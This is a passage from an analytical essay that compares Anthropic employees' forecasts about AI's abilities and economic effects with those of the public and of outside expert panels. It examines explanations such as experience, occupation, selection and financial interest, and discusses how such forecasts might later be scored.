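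This fits the answers about time saved, but it fits less well with the finding that the groups agreed about AI's present abilities, because people with access to stronger models should rate those abilities higher. The list of eight tasks may have been too short to reveal the difference. Or experience may matter mainly because it shows people how AI is improving. An engineer who has watched several generations of Claude take over parts of the job can extend that trend to 2030, while someone who tried a chatbot twice hasn't seen the improvement.

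Some of the gap in how much of their own work people expect AI to be able to do may come from differences in their jobs. In the public survey, workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to take on the smallest share of their work, and those in technology, business and finance expected more. Few people at Anthropic work in trades or transport. The two groups' answers could both be right, for example if an electrician says 10% and a programmer says 80%. A fairer test would compare people in the same occupation, such as programmers at Anthropic and programmers elsewhere.

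Anthropic's staff expect high unemployment, but using AI a lot doesn't lead everyone to that view. In Anthropic's earlier survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Anthropic's staff use AI even more than these daily users. Worrying about job losses isn't the same as forecasting them, but if experience alone shaped people's views, we would expect the two groups of heavy users to be more alike.

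### From ability to practical change

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about how soon it will change the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

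On this view, a hospital could have a model that reads scans better than its doctors and still take years to start using it. Someone has to test it on the hospital's own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain staff and persuade an insurer to pay. A better model speeds up few of these steps. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) similarly argues that people often adopt AI more slowly than the technology industry predicts.

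Anthropic provides some evidence for this. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck there. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the company's reports, says that agents spent 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. A tax office will probably find it even harder than an AI company does to keep up with its agents.

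Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes at Anthropic may show what is coming elsewhere. By that estimate, an ordinary office in early 2028 would resemble Anthropic in August 2026. But Anthropic is a young software company that had few old systems to replace, and its staff chose to work on AI. Its lead over a court or a building firm could be much longer than 18 months.

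Beliefs about adoption can help explain the gap in implied growth, but they shouldn't affect answers about a Nobel-level discovery or about how much of a job AI will be *able* to do. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and his co-authors could expect such a discovery by 2030 and still expect modest growth. The 39% and 91% therefore reflect a disagreement about what AI will be able to do, unless many respondents ignored the wording and answered about what would actually happen.

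### Selection and financial interest

Anthropic's staff might have expected rapid progress before they joined. Someone who thinks AI is overrated is less likely to apply to an AI company or to stay at one. If so, some of the 91% would have given the same answer without using the company's tools. Colleagues who talk every day may also come to share a view.

Staff could also have a financial reason to believe in rapid progress. According to its *Announcements* page, Anthropic began presenting its planned share offering to investors on 10 November, less than a month after it published the survey. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it later that month as a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect AI to transform the economy, and people more easily believe forecasts that would make them rich.

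The answers on unemployment are harder to explain this way. A forecast of unemployment above 12% invites regulation and public anger, so an employee trying to promote the company would have reason to avoid making one. But sincere answers can still be biased, and the public has interests too. Someone whose savings depend on keeping a job in accounting may prefer not to believe that AI will soon do most of that work.

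Anthropic asked each employee only once, so the survey can't separate selection from experience. Anthropic could ask new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. If their answers started near 91%, selection would be the better explanation. If they started closer to the public's and then rose, the better explanation would be experience or the influence of colleagues. To tell experience from colleagues' influence, Anthropic could give its best tools to a random sample of outsiders and see whether their forecasts changed.

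On current evidence, experience and selection both seem likely to matter, and the difference in occupations clearly affects how people answer questions about their own work. The only support for the financial interest explanation is that developers have a motive.

### What other experts think

People who work on AI don't all think like Anthropic's staff. In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *What Do You Think About AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that there is no definitive list of AI experts, so Pew chose people who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Some of them worked on business, ethics or AI's effects on society.

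Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Stanford HAI gives the shares for particular areas:

| Expect a positive effect on | US adults | AI experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 48 |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 40 |
| Schools | 24% | 61% | 37 |
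| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% | 15 |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 2 |

The experts were about as gloomy as the public about elections and the news, which suggests they weren't simply enthusiasts. The two groups also agreed about regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying that the government wouldn't go far enough.

In Pew's survey, 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, the staff expected higher unemployment than the public did. AI progressed in the two years between the surveys, and Pew asked about 20 years ahead while Anthropic asked about 2030. Still, it would be a poor summary of the two surveys to say that insiders are optimistic about AI and the public is pessimistic.

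Pew's questions also mix predictions with values, as many polls about AI do. According to Communications of the ACM, a survey by University College London found that AI researchers tend to blame public distrust on a lack of knowledge. But a teacher who learned more about chatbots might still think they are bad for schools.

### Dates from forecasting panels

Some experts expect slower progress than Anthropic's staff do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel that included experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). It asked when AI would perform better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

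The 2030 and 2050 dates come from questions that differ too much to support the conclusion that Anthropic's staff are 20 years more optimistic than outside experts.

A Nobel-level discovery has to happen only once, in any field, whereas the panel's milestone has to be reached in every occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one. Suppose there are 100 occupations and AI has a 99% chance of mastering each by 2040. If the chances were independent, the chance of mastering all of them by then would be only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). In reality the chance would be higher, because an advance that helps with one job often helps with others. Still, one person could, without contradiction, expect a great discovery in 2029 and mastery of the last occupation in 2050. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right about open-ended tasks, we should expect a long wait between the two.

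The panel's dates also leave out the possibility that the milestone never arrives, or arrives after 2100. A forecaster might give that a 20% chance and have a median date of 2050 if the milestone does arrive by 2100. The forecaster's chance of the milestone by 2050 is then half of the remaining 80%, or 40%, so they think it probably won't arrive by then.

The share of people who expect an outcome also isn't the probability they assign to it. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 60% likely, all of them might say they expected it, and the survey would record 100%. If every member of the public thought it was 45% likely, the survey would record zero. Two groups can therefore look much further apart than their estimates are.

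Comparisons are safer when both groups answer the same question, as they did in the institute's separate set of 68 forecasts, which Stanford HAI describes. On questions about AI's abilities, the public's view matched the experts' in only 9% of cases. When the two differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time and faster progress 29% of the time. The public therefore tends to be more sceptical than experts, as it does in Anthropic's survey, though not on every question.

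### Which forecasts can already be scored?

Most forecasts by the public and AI experts are for dates that have not yet arrived. The clearest result so far is on FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems from the previous section. By September 2026, a model had passed the public's median forecast for 2030. The experts' median was 25 points higher than the public's, and closer to the model's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier. This is only one test, in a subject where computers can check answers, and experts' forecasts may not be more accurate than the public's in other areas.

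*AI Expectations and Outcomes* covers a longer record, comparing American companies' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Companies at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently their predictions have been close. Their predictions took time to become accurate, even though predicting their own behaviour a short time ahead should be easier than predicting the whole economy in 2030.

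In these two results, the public underestimated an ability, while companies at first overestimated how soon they would use one. Kapoor and his co-authors would expect this, although two cases can't establish a pattern.

Experts have also misjudged how often people use AI now. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew said that nearly 80% of AI experts thought Americans interacted with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of Americans said that they did. People often use AI without noticing, so the true figure is probably above 27%. But an expert who overestimates current use may also expect the rest of the economy to change sooner than it will.

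Half of the public's answers in the Anthropic study concern 2027, and these will be the first that anyone can score. Scoring them will require deciding what AI is "able" to do, which is easier for an email than for a great discovery. Because the staff answered only about 2030, the results at the end of 2027 won't show whether the public or the staff forecast better.
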